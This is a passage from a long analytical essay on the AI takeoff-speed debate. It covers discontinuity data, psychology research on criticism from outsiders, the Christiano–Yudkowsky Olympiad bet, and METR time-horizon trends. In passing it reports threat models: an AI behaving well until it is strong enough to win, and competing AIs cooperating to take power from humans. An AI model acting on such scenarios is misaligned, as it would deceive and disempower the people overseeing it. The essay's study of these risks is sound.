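In the first economy, output more than doubles between the end of year 2 and the end of year 6, so the takeoff is slow. In the second, output grows by only 52 percent in the four years before year 8, so the takeoff is fast. Yet the second economy still has a year of 10 percent growth and another of 30 percent. Yudkowsky's main scenario, by contrast, was that growth stays around 5 percent until everybody suddenly dies.

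AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* checked whether world output had ever broken Christiano's pattern at any speed. It found two apparent cases. Output doubled in the thousand years after 4000 BC without first having doubled over any four-thousand-year period, and something similar probably happened between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of farming. The Industrial Revolution did not break the pattern. These results make a fast takeoff look unusual, as Christiano intended when he set the threshold roughly where a fast takeoff would break any plausible precedent. But estimates of ancient output are very rough, and someone who expects AI to matter more than farming won't be surprised if it breaks the pattern too.

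World output may also be a poor way to detect dangerous AI. Christiano's test relies on it, and so combines a claim about how AI will improve with a claim about how quickly the world will adopt it. Christiano expected AI of intermediate ability to take an intermediate time to spread through the economy. Yudkowsky blamed most of the delay on regulation and bureaucracy, which better AI doesn't remove. He noted that researchers could already design a vaccine in a day, and that an AI that could build houses would still need permission to build them. A person can therefore believe that AI will improve gradually and still expect output to stay on trend until a catastrophe.

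### Measuring jumps

AI Impacts measures a discontinuity by how many years early an advance arrived. Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago, had been gaining two units a year, and has now reached 800. At that rate, the gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

In 2018 the project described advances worth more than ten years of progress as rare. It had verified about five and knew of other likely cases. It excluded the first appearance of a new thing, because going from zero to one counts as infinitely many years of progress even when the change is uninteresting, as with the first scooter of a particular brand.

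The full study, AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), began three years before the essays and reached its main results in April 2020. The researchers searched for inventions that might have caused jumps and offered rewards for suggestions. For each invention, they chose something to measure, such as how much cotton one person could clean in a day, and collected historical figures. They compared every new figure with the earlier trend and called a jump "robust" if it clearly fell outside any reasonable continuation of that trend.

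| In 38 trends | All jumps | Robust jumps |
|---|---|---|
| Worth at least ten years | 88 | 20 |
| Worth at least a hundred years | 39 | 14 |
| Trends with a jump of at least a hundred years | 15 | 12 |

Only ten events produced the fourteen largest robust jumps, because a single event can affect several trends. The atomic bomb was the most extreme. Over about a thousand years, explosives had improved from half to twice the power of TNT by weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, a jump equal to about seven thousand years of progress at the earlier rate.

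*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) described the causes of several of the others. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, apparently because its designer thought a ship that large would be good, and it lost money for years. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best ocean liner. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but this did not shorten the Atlantic crossing until they could fly far enough to make it.

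Long-range missiles produced a jump in 1957 in the same way. These two cases support Yudkowsky's point that steady progress in one quantity can cause a jump in another. They also suggest that such jumps are sometimes predictable, since anyone who followed the speed and range of rockets could have predicted the one in 1957.

Grace concluded that large jumps were "more common than I thought", though still not that common. About a third of the trends had a robust jump of at least a hundred years' worth of progress, and these jumps accounted for 14 percent of the progress in an average trend. The team had deliberately chosen trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so these figures are closer to an upper limit than to an average for technology. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate survey, found "big" discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies and assumed that a third of these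 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which would leave 8 percent.

Two other patterns bear on AI. Trends in product features, such as ship size, averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for other trends. People usually care less about one feature than about whether the whole product is worth buying, so this fits Christiano's claim that quantities nobody is directly optimizing change more abruptly, though Grace hadn't tested that explanation. She also found that the growth rate of 15 trends had changed sharply at some point, and in 14 of them a jump coincided with such a change. A jump may therefore be a sign of more fast progress to come, which would make it harder to recover from the first surprise.

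The study included only two trends in AI, chess ratings and results from the image-recognition contest that AlexNet won. Neither had a jump equal to ten years of progress at the previous rate, although the contest data covered just two years before AlexNet.

These results came too late to persuade anyone in 2018, and some people remembered the project's findings as stronger than they were. One reader had come to summarise Grace's 2020 report as "discontinuities barely happen at all, maybe nukes". When they reread it about two years later, they were surprised by how many discontinuities the researchers had found.

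### How Christiano's case differed from Hanson's

Christiano kept Hanson's expectation that AI would develop through many weaker systems, but he gave a simpler reason for it and dropped much of the rest of Hanson's argument.

| Subject | Hanson | Christiano | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker AI before stronger AI | Yes, because ability comes from many small insights | Yes, because worse versions are easier to build and still valuable | Kept, with a new reason |
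| Evidence from past technology | Central | Central | Kept |
| What a mind is like | Messy, with many parts | Irrelevant to the conclusion | Dropped |
| First human-level AI | Probably emulations of human brains | AI that developers optimize for usefulness | Dropped |
| One project against the world | The main question | Secondary to what happens before AGI | Moved into the background |
| Chimps and humans | Humans crossed a threshold in sharing culture | Evolution wasn't selecting for technology | New |
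| Test of a slow takeoff | None that both sides accepted | A four-year doubling before a one-year doubling | New |
| Work on AI safety | Mostly too early | Urgent | Reversed |

The last row was probably the most important for people already working on AI safety. Christiano argued that a slow takeoff means AI has larger effects sooner, because weak systems transform the world before strong ones exist. Governments and researchers would have only a few years to react, so they needed to prepare in advance.

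In the discussion under his post, Christiano said he expected only months to pass between AI that is better than humans at everything and an explosion of progress beyond human understanding. He added that if nobody had solved the safety problem, people would be dead before either point. Raemon wrote afterward that the exchange had considerably changed their picture of the disagreement.

Yudkowsky called it disingenuous to say that a slow takeoff would have larger effects sooner. The effects come sooner relative to the arrival of superintelligence, but people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect superintelligence itself to arrive later, so a slow takeoff might begin only shortly before a fast one would have finished. He was right that the claim assumes a fixed date for superintelligence. Christiano's point about preparation doesn't depend on that date, because changes packed into a few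 years leave little time to prepare whenever they begin.

### How readers reacted

One reader found Christiano's post more convincing than they usually found Hanson's side of the debate, but saw no obvious difference between the two views and asked whether this was the same position in a different style. Christiano replied that Hanson made more detailed claims, such as about the messiness of minds, and that he rejected many of them.

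Another reader spent five minutes working out a summary that Christiano accepted: developers have to trade one good quality of an AI against another, such as generality against speed, and the best available combinations improve only gradually. This reader found the argument "reasonably persuasive". Raemon drew a graph of the two kinds of takeoff, which some readers later valued more than the essay.

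One reader had expected a stronger essay and became less confident in continuous takeoff after reading it. Christiano replied that people who know his views *should* move away from them about half the time when they hear his arguments. If they could predict that an essay would move them towards his views, they should already have moved before reading it.

One reader suggested that a new algorithm might make a hopelessly slow calculation easy, and that such a breakthrough could set off a fast takeoff. Christiano knew of no example with much economic effect, and wrote that his view would probably change a lot if such cases were common. The reader's only example was an unpublished result in a small academic field.

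In his first response, preserved in *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*, Yudkowsky wrote that Grace's piece "already raises the level of debate by a lot". But he couldn't see how the fact that evolution hadn't selected for scientific ability answered the point that humans had become good at science so quickly. His colleague Nate Soares objected to the word "discontinuity". Soares expected someone to build a new kind of system that improved much faster than existing ones, and compared this to the moment when Google's search engine went from not working to working a little. Grace replied that by "discontinuity" she had usually meant one system doing much better than the previous one, which is close to what Soares feared.

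Yudkowsky hoped to write a fuller answer soon. In April 2019, fourteen months after the essays, a LessWrong user asked where the rebuttals were, and wrote that the longer none appeared, the less weight they gave to the possibility that believers in fast takeoff were right. Another reader mostly accepted the case for continuous takeoff but held back because they knew many people still believed in a fast one. Both readers treated other people's beliefs or silence as evidence, alongside the arguments.

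When LessWrong's users later reviewed the site's posts from 2018, one ranked the arguments in *Takeoff Speeds* among the most important conceptual progress in AI safety of the previous few years, and wrote that they had "shifted a lot of people's opinions significantly". Another praised the essay's fairness to its opponents but didn't want it on the list of the year's best posts, because it would make little sense to anyone who hadn't followed the foom debate. A third would have nominated the AI Impacts page too, but thought nobody had posted it on the site.

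## Did it matter that the new advocates were insiders?

By 2018 Christiano and Grace had both worked on AI risk for years. Christiano, a safety researcher at OpenAI, had helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and in 2017 he and his colleagues had shown that people could train an AI by repeatedly choosing the better of two examples of its behaviour. Grace ran AI Impacts and had recently led a widely reported survey asking machine-learning researchers when they expected human-level AI. She and Christiano had created the first AI Impacts website together a few years earlier, so they already knew each other when they made similar arguments in 2018.

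Hanson was closer to these people than most critics are to the groups they criticise. He had shared a blog with Yudkowsky, and MIRI had published his half of their debate. But he thought the field was starting work far too early, which made him an outsider on the question that mattered most to its members.

The delay may have had a social cause. Many people had joined the field because the argument for a fast takeoff convinced them. They discounted Hanson as someone who didn't grasp the danger, and listened to Christiano because he shared their sense of urgency and worked on the same problem.

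People who discount outsiders' arguments in this way can have reasons other than tribal loyalty. If a critic shares nearly all of your premises and still rejects one conclusion, there may well be something wrong with that conclusion. It is harder to tell what the disagreement is about when the critic also rejects your timelines, your picture of the mind and your choice of career.

Christiano seems to have assumed that readers gave him some credit in advance. Replying to the reader whom the essay had made less confident in continuous takeoff, he wrote that he hoped such shifts usually came partly from a shrinking "peer disagreement adjustment", the allowance people make for a view because someone they respect holds it. Christiano's standing may therefore have made this reader more confident in his view before the essay appeared.

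### Hanson's complaint

In a 2019 interview with AI Impacts, Hanson said that he had written about AI risk on and off for years and got "very little engagement". By his account, Yudkowsky and others debated their critics until they had funding and recognition, and then stopped. After that, he said, they were most eager to answer high-status people. When someone famous made a careless quip at a conference, people worried about AI would send messages and recruit others to explain what the famous person had missed, while the critics who had thought about the subject longest still had no reply.

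Hanson wanted someone to fund an event where the two sides would talk to each other. He also wanted people worried about AI to estimate how many of those who agreed with them had the same reasons.

The record only partly supports Hanson's complaint. The Jane Street debate, the summary that MIRI commissioned, the free book and the exchange about AlphaGo Zero all came after Yudkowsky had an institute and donors. Hanson had also recently argued with Christiano. He took Christiano's post about how AI might go wrong to mean that smarter agents are harder for their employers to control, and replied that economists who study this problem had found no such pattern. Christiano answered that he hadn't been making that argument, which left Hanson "kind of baffled". Hanson could get an answer from a leading insider, but the two still had no shared understanding of their disagreement.

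Insiders could also wait a long time for a detailed response. Yudkowsky commented briefly on *Takeoff Speeds* at first, but he wrote the detailed response that he and Christiano later published in September 2021, three and a half years after the essay. He wrote it because Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, had asked him to.

The clearest sign that agreeing with Hanson could count against someone also dates from 2021. While arguing with Christiano about bets, Yudkowsky referred to the sort of person who "gets taken in by Hanson's arguments in 2008" and is later caught off guard by AlphaGo and GPT-3. Christiano called this condescending. But Yudkowsky was Hanson's opponent, and he based his low opinion on his view that events had gone against Hanson. His remark is weak evidence of how other readers had treated Hanson ten years earlier.

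### Experiments on criticism from outsiders

Psychologists have found an "intergroup sensitivity effect": people take criticism of their group worse from an outsider than from a member, even when the words are the same. *It's OK if we say it, but you can't* (Hornsey, Oppes and Svensson, 2002) reported three early experiments on it. People were about equally open to praise from either source, so they weren't simply ignoring outsiders.

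Knowing a group well does little to protect an outsider who criticizes it. *It's ok if we say it, no one else can* (2004), from the University of Queensland, found that Australians were as defensive towards a foreigner who had lived and worked in Australia for several years as towards one who had never been there. In *Criticizing Groups from the Inside and the Outside*, Hornsey and Imani (2004) ran three experiments to test whether people respond to a critic's experience or identity. People received criticism from even experienced outsiders worse than criticism from insiders, mostly because they doubted that the outsiders meant to be constructive. Esposo, Hornsey and Spoor (2013), in *Shooting the messenger*, found that people reject outside critics regardless of how good their arguments are. If readers treated Hanson this way, better arguments would hardly have helped him.

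Thürmer, McCrea and Beck (2025) measured the size of the effect in *Message source effects on rejection and costly punishment of criticism across cultures*. They had 2,207 people in Canada, China and Japan read four short comments, each describing the people of one country as difficult to work with. Participants believed each comment came either from someone of that country or from a foreigner. Software matched comments to sources at random, so differences in wording could not explain the result.

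Participants found comments about their own country less constructive when they came from foreigners rather than insiders, by 0.32 standard deviations. If the differences follow a bell curve, about 63 in 100 participants rated the insider's comment as more constructive, compared with 50 if the source made no difference.

Participants could also punish a commenter by withholding tickets for a lottery with a prize of about $50. Participants received five tickets plus one for every two they gave, so punishing a commenter left them with fewer tickets too. They still gave foreign commenters fewer tickets, though this effect was smaller, at 0.20 standard deviations.

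Loyalty to one's own group doesn't fully explain the pattern. In *Rules of engagement*, Adelman and Verkuyten (2019) asked 808 ethnic Dutch adults about a man who had put up a poster in Gouda reading either "The Dutch are the problem" or "Refugees are the problem". The man had either a Dutch or a Middle Eastern name. On a scale from 1 to 7, agreement averaged 3.48 when he blamed the group his name suggested was his own and 2.94 when he blamed the other.

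Participants applied this rule to their own side too. They agreed less with a Dutch man who blamed refugees (2.96) than with one who blamed the Dutch (3.75). In two further experiments, Adelman and Verkuyten traced the preference to a belief that people who criticise their own group are more constructive and know more about it. Somebody new to AI risk in 2018, with no stake in the field, might therefore also have been more receptive to Christiano than to Hanson. But average agreement with internal critics was still below the midpoint of the scale.

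These results are hard to apply to Hanson. The participants reacted on the spot to a few lines in which a stranger insulted a whole nation or ethnic group. Hanson argued at length about technology, over several years, with people who took pride in following arguments, and his claim that AI will improve in many small steps doesn't insult anybody. The experiments are more relevant to what he said in 2019 about the field itself, such as his remark that people used AI risk "to really shame everybody into saying it's the priority". A small bias at each encounter might still add up over ten years by affecting whom people read, invite and answer, but none of these experiments tested that.

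It is also unclear whether readers saw Hanson as an outsider or as a difficult member of the group. In two studies, Tarrant and Campbell (*Responses to within‐group criticism*) found that people think worse of a critic from their own group if that critic had earlier broken the group's norms. Hanson may have been such a critic, since he belonged to the circle around the blog but rejected a belief that had brought many of its members together.

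Adelman and Verkuyten also cite experiments by Elder, Sutton and Douglas in which the insider's advantage disappeared when the critic addressed a large public audience, as everyone in the takeoff debate did. *Who says we are bad people?* (2010) reports that people can be surprisingly responsive to outsiders, especially when ignoring the criticism might make them look bad. A community that prized openness to criticism risked looking bad if it ignored Hanson, so it had a reason to listen to him, or at least to publish him.

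An insider who says something unexpected may gain extra trust. *Individual versus Group Interest Violation* (Petty, Fleming and colleagues, 2002) describes earlier studies that found this effect, but reports it only for speakers who went against their personal interest. It isn't clear that Christiano did so, because he thought his safety work was urgent whether takeoff was slow or fast.

### Who joins and who leaves

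Opinion in a field can also shift because the people in it change. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin compared the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died at the height of their careers with similar fields whose leading scientists were still alive. After a death, the scientist's collaborators published much less in the field, while people who had never worked with the scientist published about 8 percent more. These additional papers were unusually likely to be highly cited. Outsiders had apparently been reluctant to challenge a leading scientist who was still alive.

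The parallel with AI risk is loose, because Yudkowsky was alive and arguing in 2018 and his challengers were colleagues. The study also counts papers and citations, which don't show who persuaded whom. But AI safety grew quickly after 2014, and newcomers may account for some of the apparent change of mind. In a LessWrong discussion from around 2020, someone argued that researchers had moved away from Bostrom's original arguments because those arguments weren't convincing. A commenter suspected that much of the change came from "different people writing about it rather than people changing their minds".

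People who leave a field also affect what it seems to believe. *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* quotes a model of this by the economist Philip Trammell. In the model, people who come across an unusual claim hear a first round of arguments, and how strong the arguments seem to each person depends on their true strength plus some luck. Those who find the arguments weak lose interest. The others raise objections and hear a second round in reply, and the process repeats. After a few rounds, most of the people who know the arguments well believe the claim, even if most people chosen at random would reject it after a full hearing.

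For example, suppose an argument has five steps, and each person has an 80 percent chance of accepting each one. Only about a third of people will accept all five (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Each of the others drops out over a step that four in five people accept. Those who remain can truthfully say that nearly everyone who has studied the whole argument believes it, and that most people reject any given skeptic's objection. Hanson's main objection was to locality, and the people who had stayed to work on foom had mostly accepted that step already.

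One reader of the post replied that bad criticism can be informative. This reader had become more worried about AI over four years, partly from reading critics such as Hanson, who "didn't seem to even understand or address the main points". *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* expresses "huge respect" for Hanson's reasoning but also finds his arguments ineffective. Both writers had read Hanson and considered his arguments. Still, a person who unconsciously discounts an outsider would probably describe the experience the same way, so such testimony can't rule out that bias.

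Another commenter noticed that Trammell's model implies that believers in a mistaken claim should be easy to convert. If they believe it mostly because of luck in the early rounds, one more good counterargument should change many of their minds, yet people usually expect committed minorities to be stubborn. The events of 2018 look more like the model's prediction. Christiano offered a new answer about chimpanzees, and several readers shifted their views soon after reading it, which is hard to reconcile with a group that had united against gradualism.

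### The timing

Being an insider does not seem to have been enough to change opinion, because insiders had taken the gradualist case seriously for years without a visible shift. Grace argued for it on her blog in 2009 and again in MIRI's reading group in 2014, where Christiano also commented. At least one reader of Christiano's 2018 essay already knew his view. Shulman, an insider in 2008, took Hanson's scenario seriously too, but he is weaker evidence because he argued that it could still end in a concentrated takeover.

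This evidence is consistent with a weaker explanation, that opinion shifted only when a prominent insider made the case publicly and at length. Grace's blog in 2009 had far less standing than a safety researcher at OpenAI, and people who hear a colleague's opinion in conversation may not think it through. But Christiano's essay also contained new arguments and a new definition of slow takeoff, so nobody can tell how much of its effect was due to his standing.

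The closest thing to a direct comparison is the reader who found Christiano more convincing than Hanson but saw no obvious difference between their positions. Christiano's argument was also longer and more detailed than Hanson's, so the reader's preference may not have been due to who was making it. A fair test would have been to show some readers *Takeoff Speeds* under Hanson's name. It would also help to know how readers responded to an outsider who thought AI safety was urgent, or to a prominent insider who thought it could wait, to separate distrust of Hanson from dislike of his conclusion.

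Christiano's standing had little effect on the people who disagreed with him most. Yudkowsky considered him better informed than most of Hanson's sympathisers and still rejected his argument. The readers who changed their minds mentioned chimpanzees and the meaning of "slow", and none said they trusted Christiano more than Hanson. People seldom give that sort of reason, even to themselves, so this is only weak evidence that trust didn't matter. Christiano's standing probably made people read the essay more carefully and charitably, but did less than the new argument to change their minds.

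### What surviving criticism is worth

Before 2018, believers in foom could point out that their argument had survived years of criticism. How much this should have reassured them depends on how likely a flawed argument was to survive. Someone who starts out giving an argument a 50 percent chance of being sound should afterwards give it

probability that it is sound = 1 ÷ (1 + *s*)

where *s* is the chance that a flawed argument would have survived, and a sound one always does.

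Suppose ten critics examine the argument independently, and each has a 30 percent chance of finding a flaw if there is one. The chance that all ten miss it is 0.7 to the tenth power, or about 3 percent. If none of them finds a flaw, someone who started with 50 percent confidence in the argument should now be about 97 percent confident.

Suppose all ten critics share an assumption that none of them questions, and there is a 60 percent chance that the flaw, if it exists, is in that assumption. The chance that a flawed argument survives is then 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.03, or about 61 percent, and confidence should rise only to about 62 percent.

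Another critic who shares the assumption would add almost nothing. An outsider who doubts it, and so has a 30 percent chance of finding the flaw wherever it is, would add much more, but only if the group listens. If the group dismisses half of the outsider's correct objections, accepting no objection is also weaker evidence that there is no flaw.

| Critics who have found no flaw | Confidence that the argument is sound |
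|---|---|
| None yet | 50% |
| Ten independent critics | 97% |
| Ten critics who share an assumption | 62% |
| The same ten and another like them | 62% |
| The same ten and one outsider | 70% |
| The same ten and one outsider whom the group ignores half the time | 66% |

The numbers are invented, but AI safety researchers did share assumptions that many of them later dropped. One participant in the LessWrong discussion recalled two from five or ten years earlier. The first was that an advanced AI would maximise a utility function, a numerical score for how good each outcome is. The second was that its first priority would be to make itself more intelligent, which led some researchers to study how an AI could rewrite itself without changing its goals. Someone who accepted both assumptions could have checked the rest of the argument for foom and found nothing wrong.

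However, insiders did much of the questioning of these assumptions. Christiano had argued in 2014 that safe self-improvement would turn out to be a special case of reasoning under uncertainty, and so didn't need its own research programme. Another participant thought researchers may have had to work with the old assumptions for a while before they could see what was wrong with them. If so, a group can find its shared mistakes without outsiders, though it may take years.

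The same arithmetic applies to the gradual view. If readers went easier on *Takeoff Speeds* because a colleague had written it, its survival should have reassured them less. The reader who asked in April 2019 where the rebuttals were took their absence as a point in the essay's favour, but the silence of critics who hadn't examined the argument was not evidence for it. If only two of the ten critics in the example had looked and found no flaw, confidence should have risen from 50 percent to about 67 percent, not 97.

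## Whose view was accepted, and have events supported it?

Christiano's view spread after 2018, and it kept more of Yudkowsky's outlook than of Hanson's. People came to expect AI to improve without one giant leap, but they still expected the whole change to take a few years and to be very dangerous. Events since then mostly fit that view. AI has also improved faster than many gradualists expected, and nobody has yet seen what happens when AI does nearly all the work of improving AI.

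### Opinion after 2018

When a LessWrong user asked in April 2019 where the rebuttals to Christiano and Grace were, someone from MIRI answered that its researchers hadn't had time to write one. The person added that readers shouldn't take the silence of Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleagues as agreement, and that other researchers shouldn't wait for MIRI before working on the question. People still had to assume something in the meantime, and one reader who mostly accepted continuous takeoff was already basing most of their work on it because they had no model of their own that predicted a fast takeoff.

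That year Tom Adamczewski, who had worked on the question at the Future of Humanity Institute, described how the arguments for worrying about AI had changed. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had relied on a sudden jump in ability for three of its claims: that one system could gain a decisive strategic advantage, that people couldn't fix AI's goals by trial and error, and that a badly designed AI would behave well until it was strong enough to win. Christiano and Grace argued, without assuming such a jump, that AI systems with slightly wrong goals could spread through the economy until human values had little influence. Other people worried about misuse, war between great powers, or competition eroding human values. Adamczewski found most of these newer arguments less detailed than Bostrom's.

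It looks suspicious when people change their reasons but keep their conclusion. One reply to Adamczewski gave an innocent explanation: many people had always thought a jump was unlikely, and had prepared for it because it would be a disaster. When foom came to seem less likely still, they had reason to prepare for other dangers as well, but no need to leave the field. Another reply expressed doubt that gradual progress would make AI's goals easy to correct. People might notice that a weak system's goals were slightly wrong and still not know how to fix them, and the system could be useful enough to sell anyway.

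The available polls are small, and none covers AI safety researchers as a group. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Metaculus forecasters in 2022 gave a 69 percent chance to a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense, about four points lower than before Yudkowsky and Christiano debated in 2021. In Rafael Harth's poll of readers, which used a scale from 1 (strongly with Christiano) to 9 (strongly with Yudkowsky), the median moved from 5 to 7. Metaculus forecasters therefore favored gradualism, but the debate seems to have moved people slightly away from it.

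### Closer to Yudkowsky than to Hanson

Alexander wrote in 2022 that Christiano had taken over from Hanson as the leading advocate of gradualism. He thought Hanson's scenario was less relevant than it had been in 2008 because machine learning had advanced much faster than efforts to copy brains.

In 2023, a LessWrong commenter went further, writing that much of the site had "moved past the foom argument" and solidly sided with Yudkowsky over Hanson, whose views had seemed much more plausible ten years earlier. According to the commenter, the current debate was between Yudkowsky and people like Christiano and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress.

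The commenter's forecast shows that accepting continuous progress no longer meant accepting Hanson's wider view. The commenter expected AI to go from automating 20 percent of AI research to automating all of it in a little over three years, and then to reach superintelligence in less than six months. They gave at most an 80 percent chance that several groups would still be competing at the end. Even then, they thought the competing AIs would probably cooperate to take power from humans, much as rival colonial powers fought one another and still conquered other peoples. The commenter therefore rejected the hours or days of classic foom, but didn't expect competition between several groups to protect people.

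Hanson still deserves credit for several things. No AI has gone foom, which would take weeks or hours by the definition quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*. He also predicted the shape of the industry better than Yudkowsky, who expected real AI to come from a small group. Hanson expected an industry, and large companies now build the leading systems. Nor did he deny that AI would eventually improve itself. Christiano pointed out that Hanson thought stranger AI systems might double their own productivity in weeks, within a few years of the first emulations. But Hanson did worse than Yudkowsky on the technology. He was wrong about which kind of AI would come first, and he predicted that AI able to use Cyc's hand-entered facts would come well before AI able to use ordinary human writing, which language models proved wrong.

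Yudkowsky's side also changed its mind about the role of self-improvement. In 2008 Yudkowsky had treated it as the main cause of the jump he expected in AI capability. In 2022 one of his allies told Christiano that Yudkowsky and the ally had probably confused the threshold for recursive self-improvement with other thresholds, such as the one humans crossed and chimps didn't, and added, "Oops, sorry." The ally still expected a sharp change, but thought AI might well become dangerous before it did much to improve itself.

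### Looking for a bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky spent much of their 2021 exchange looking for a prediction on which they disagreed. Yudkowsky expected business as usual until the world abruptly started to end, while Christiano expected smooth growth that would end the world smoothly. Both predicted that current trends would continue for the next few years.

Christiano and Yudkowsky compared their expectations on several topics. Christiano guessed that machine translation was worth about $100 million a year and that this would grow closer to twofold than tenfold each year. Yudkowsky thought the number of users might well leap, but was much less sure that anyone could charge for it. Christiano said he would be really surprised if somebody spent $1 billion on development and then earned $100 billion a year. Yudkowsky named developments that seemed likelier on Christiano's view than on his own,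 including a single AI model that cost $10 trillion to train, but Christiano didn't expect to see that before the dangerous period either.

The dispute was hard to settle partly because Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about which measurements mattered. Yudkowsky complained of a "shell game" in which gradualists point to a smooth curve, such as a language model's error, and then expect abilities to improve smoothly too, though nobody knows how the two are related. Christiano thought this complaint was bogus. He was happy to forecast jobs, revenue or any benchmark, and said Yudkowsky could propose something else if he disliked those. Christiano's approach was better as a method, because a view that nobody can state in measurable terms can't be shown to be wrong. But Yudkowsky's complaint was also fair, because everybody in the debate cared about AI's ability to take over the world, and there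 is no series of past figures for that.

Many small bets would have told them more than one. Suppose they had found eight events to which Christiano gave a 4 percent chance and Yudkowsky 12 percent. If none of the eight happened, the evidence would favour Christiano by two to one:

(0.96 ÷ 0.88)⁸ ≈ 2

If exactly one such event happened, the result would favour Yudkowsky by about 1.6 to one. They found one, an AI's gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best secondary-school students.

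Yudkowsky said he wouldn't be surprised at all if AI started solving theorem-proving problems in 2023 and succeeded at the Olympiad in 2024. Christiano first put the chance of Olympiad success in 2024 at about 1 percent. He raised his estimate after looking at old problems and medal thresholds, because in some years four of the six problems are enough for gold, and some of those are easy for a machine.

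Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) sets out the final terms. The bet was on whether, in any year from 2022 to 2025, an AI built before the International Mathematical Olympiad could win gold under the contest's time limits. Christiano put the chance at less than 8 percent, and Yudkowsky put it at more than 16 percent. Christiano gave a 4 percent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem. He said that a gold medal would raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 to 50 percent, and of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to 40 percent.

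Yudkowsky won his bet with Christiano on whether an AI would win gold at the International Math Olympiad. By April 2024 an AI system could solve 27 of 30 Olympiad geometry problems, slightly more than the 25.9 that an average gold medallist solves. Another system reached the silver-medal standard that July, and in July 2025 systems from Google and OpenAI both reached gold. There was some argument about the terms. Christiano wrote on the prediction market page *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that the greatest confusion was over whether the deadline was the 2025 contest or the end of that year. The market resolved to "yes", and Christiano confirmed the result.

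Yudkowsky had given the result twice the probability that Christiano did, so it should double the odds in his favour. Someone who had trusted them equally as forecasters would now favour Yudkowsky two to one. Christiano later thought even this update was too large, because neither of them had studied the question for long. Another commenter would have updated by only about 5 percent.

The result is weak evidence for or against continuity. Christiano had warned that companies had invested little in theorem proving, so he had no trend to extend, and his argument for smooth progress applied to crowded and profitable fields. Progress toward the medal also came in steps, with geometry first, then silver, then gold, each within about a year of the last, so weaker versions did come before stronger ones. But Christiano was wrong about how soon and how quickly this would happen, which matters a good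 deal to anyone who was counting on gradual progress for time to prepare.

### Davidson's model

Davidson's estimate of about three years, from AI that can automate a fifth of cognitive work to AI that can automate all of it, came from a model that treats takeoff as a distance to cross at a changing speed. The distance is measured in effective compute, which combines the amount of computing used in training with the efficiency of the algorithms. Twice the chips or algorithms twice as efficient both double it. The model assumes that harder tasks need more effective compute to automate. So

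length of takeoff = gap in effective compute ÷ how fast effective compute grows

with both quantities in factors of ten. If full automation needs ten thousand times as much effective compute as 20 percent automation, and effective compute grows tenfold each year, takeoff lasts four years.

But effective compute grows faster as AI takes over more tasks, because some of those tasks are designing chips and writing better training software. Investors who see AI doing a fifth of all cognitive work will also pay for bigger training runs. If the four tenfold increases take twelve, nine, six and three months, takeoff lasts two and a half years.

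The model is useful because people can argue about each number separately. Someone who thinks the gap is only tenfold should expect takeoff within a year, and someone who thinks companies will run short of chips should expect it to take longer. But nobody can use the model to test whether progress will be continuous, because Davidson assumed it would be. If one more insight would take AI from automating a few tasks to automating nearly all of them, as Yudkowsky thinks possible, the smooth relation the model assumes between compute and tasks doesn't hold, and its forecast will be wrong.

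### The length of tasks

The most widely discussed measure of AI progress comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR gives AI models a set of mostly software tasks and records how long skilled people take on the same tasks. A model's time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. In METR's original data, released in March 2025, the best model's horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which METR (2026) calls a smooth trend.

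The trend then steepened. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, estimates that the horizon was growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time in November at about 3.6 months, also about tenfold a year. The best public models had reached a horizon of 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

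In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the best horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours and that Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about twelve. By March she considered her forecast much too low. The November figure is close to her guess, but METR had changed the tasks, so the two are hard to compare.

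That release is a good test case for a jump. At the old rate of one doubling every seven months, going from five hours to twelve would have taken almost nine months. It took two and a half, so Opus 4.6 was about six months ahead of the trend by AI Impacts' method, which measures how early an advance arrived. METR's range for the model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the true jump could be anywhere from zero to about two years. AI Impacts counted only jumps of at least ten years. On a trend this steep, a ten-year jump would have meant a horizon more than 100,000 times longer, so not seeing one is only weak evidence for gradualism. METR's figures do show that the trend has become faster, with no single model far above it.

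ErnestScribbler (2026) checked how much this depends on METR's measurement method in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, which reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. The horizons themselves were less certain, and could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's human testers were unusually fast or slow. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which the reanalysis did not test.

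### A jump at reasoning models

In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI examined whether AI progress had sped up, using four measures: a general index that merges many benchmarks, METR's time horizons, an index of mathematical ability, and an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record, from a straight line to a curve that rises to infinity at a fixed date. Then they checked which one best predicted the following six months.

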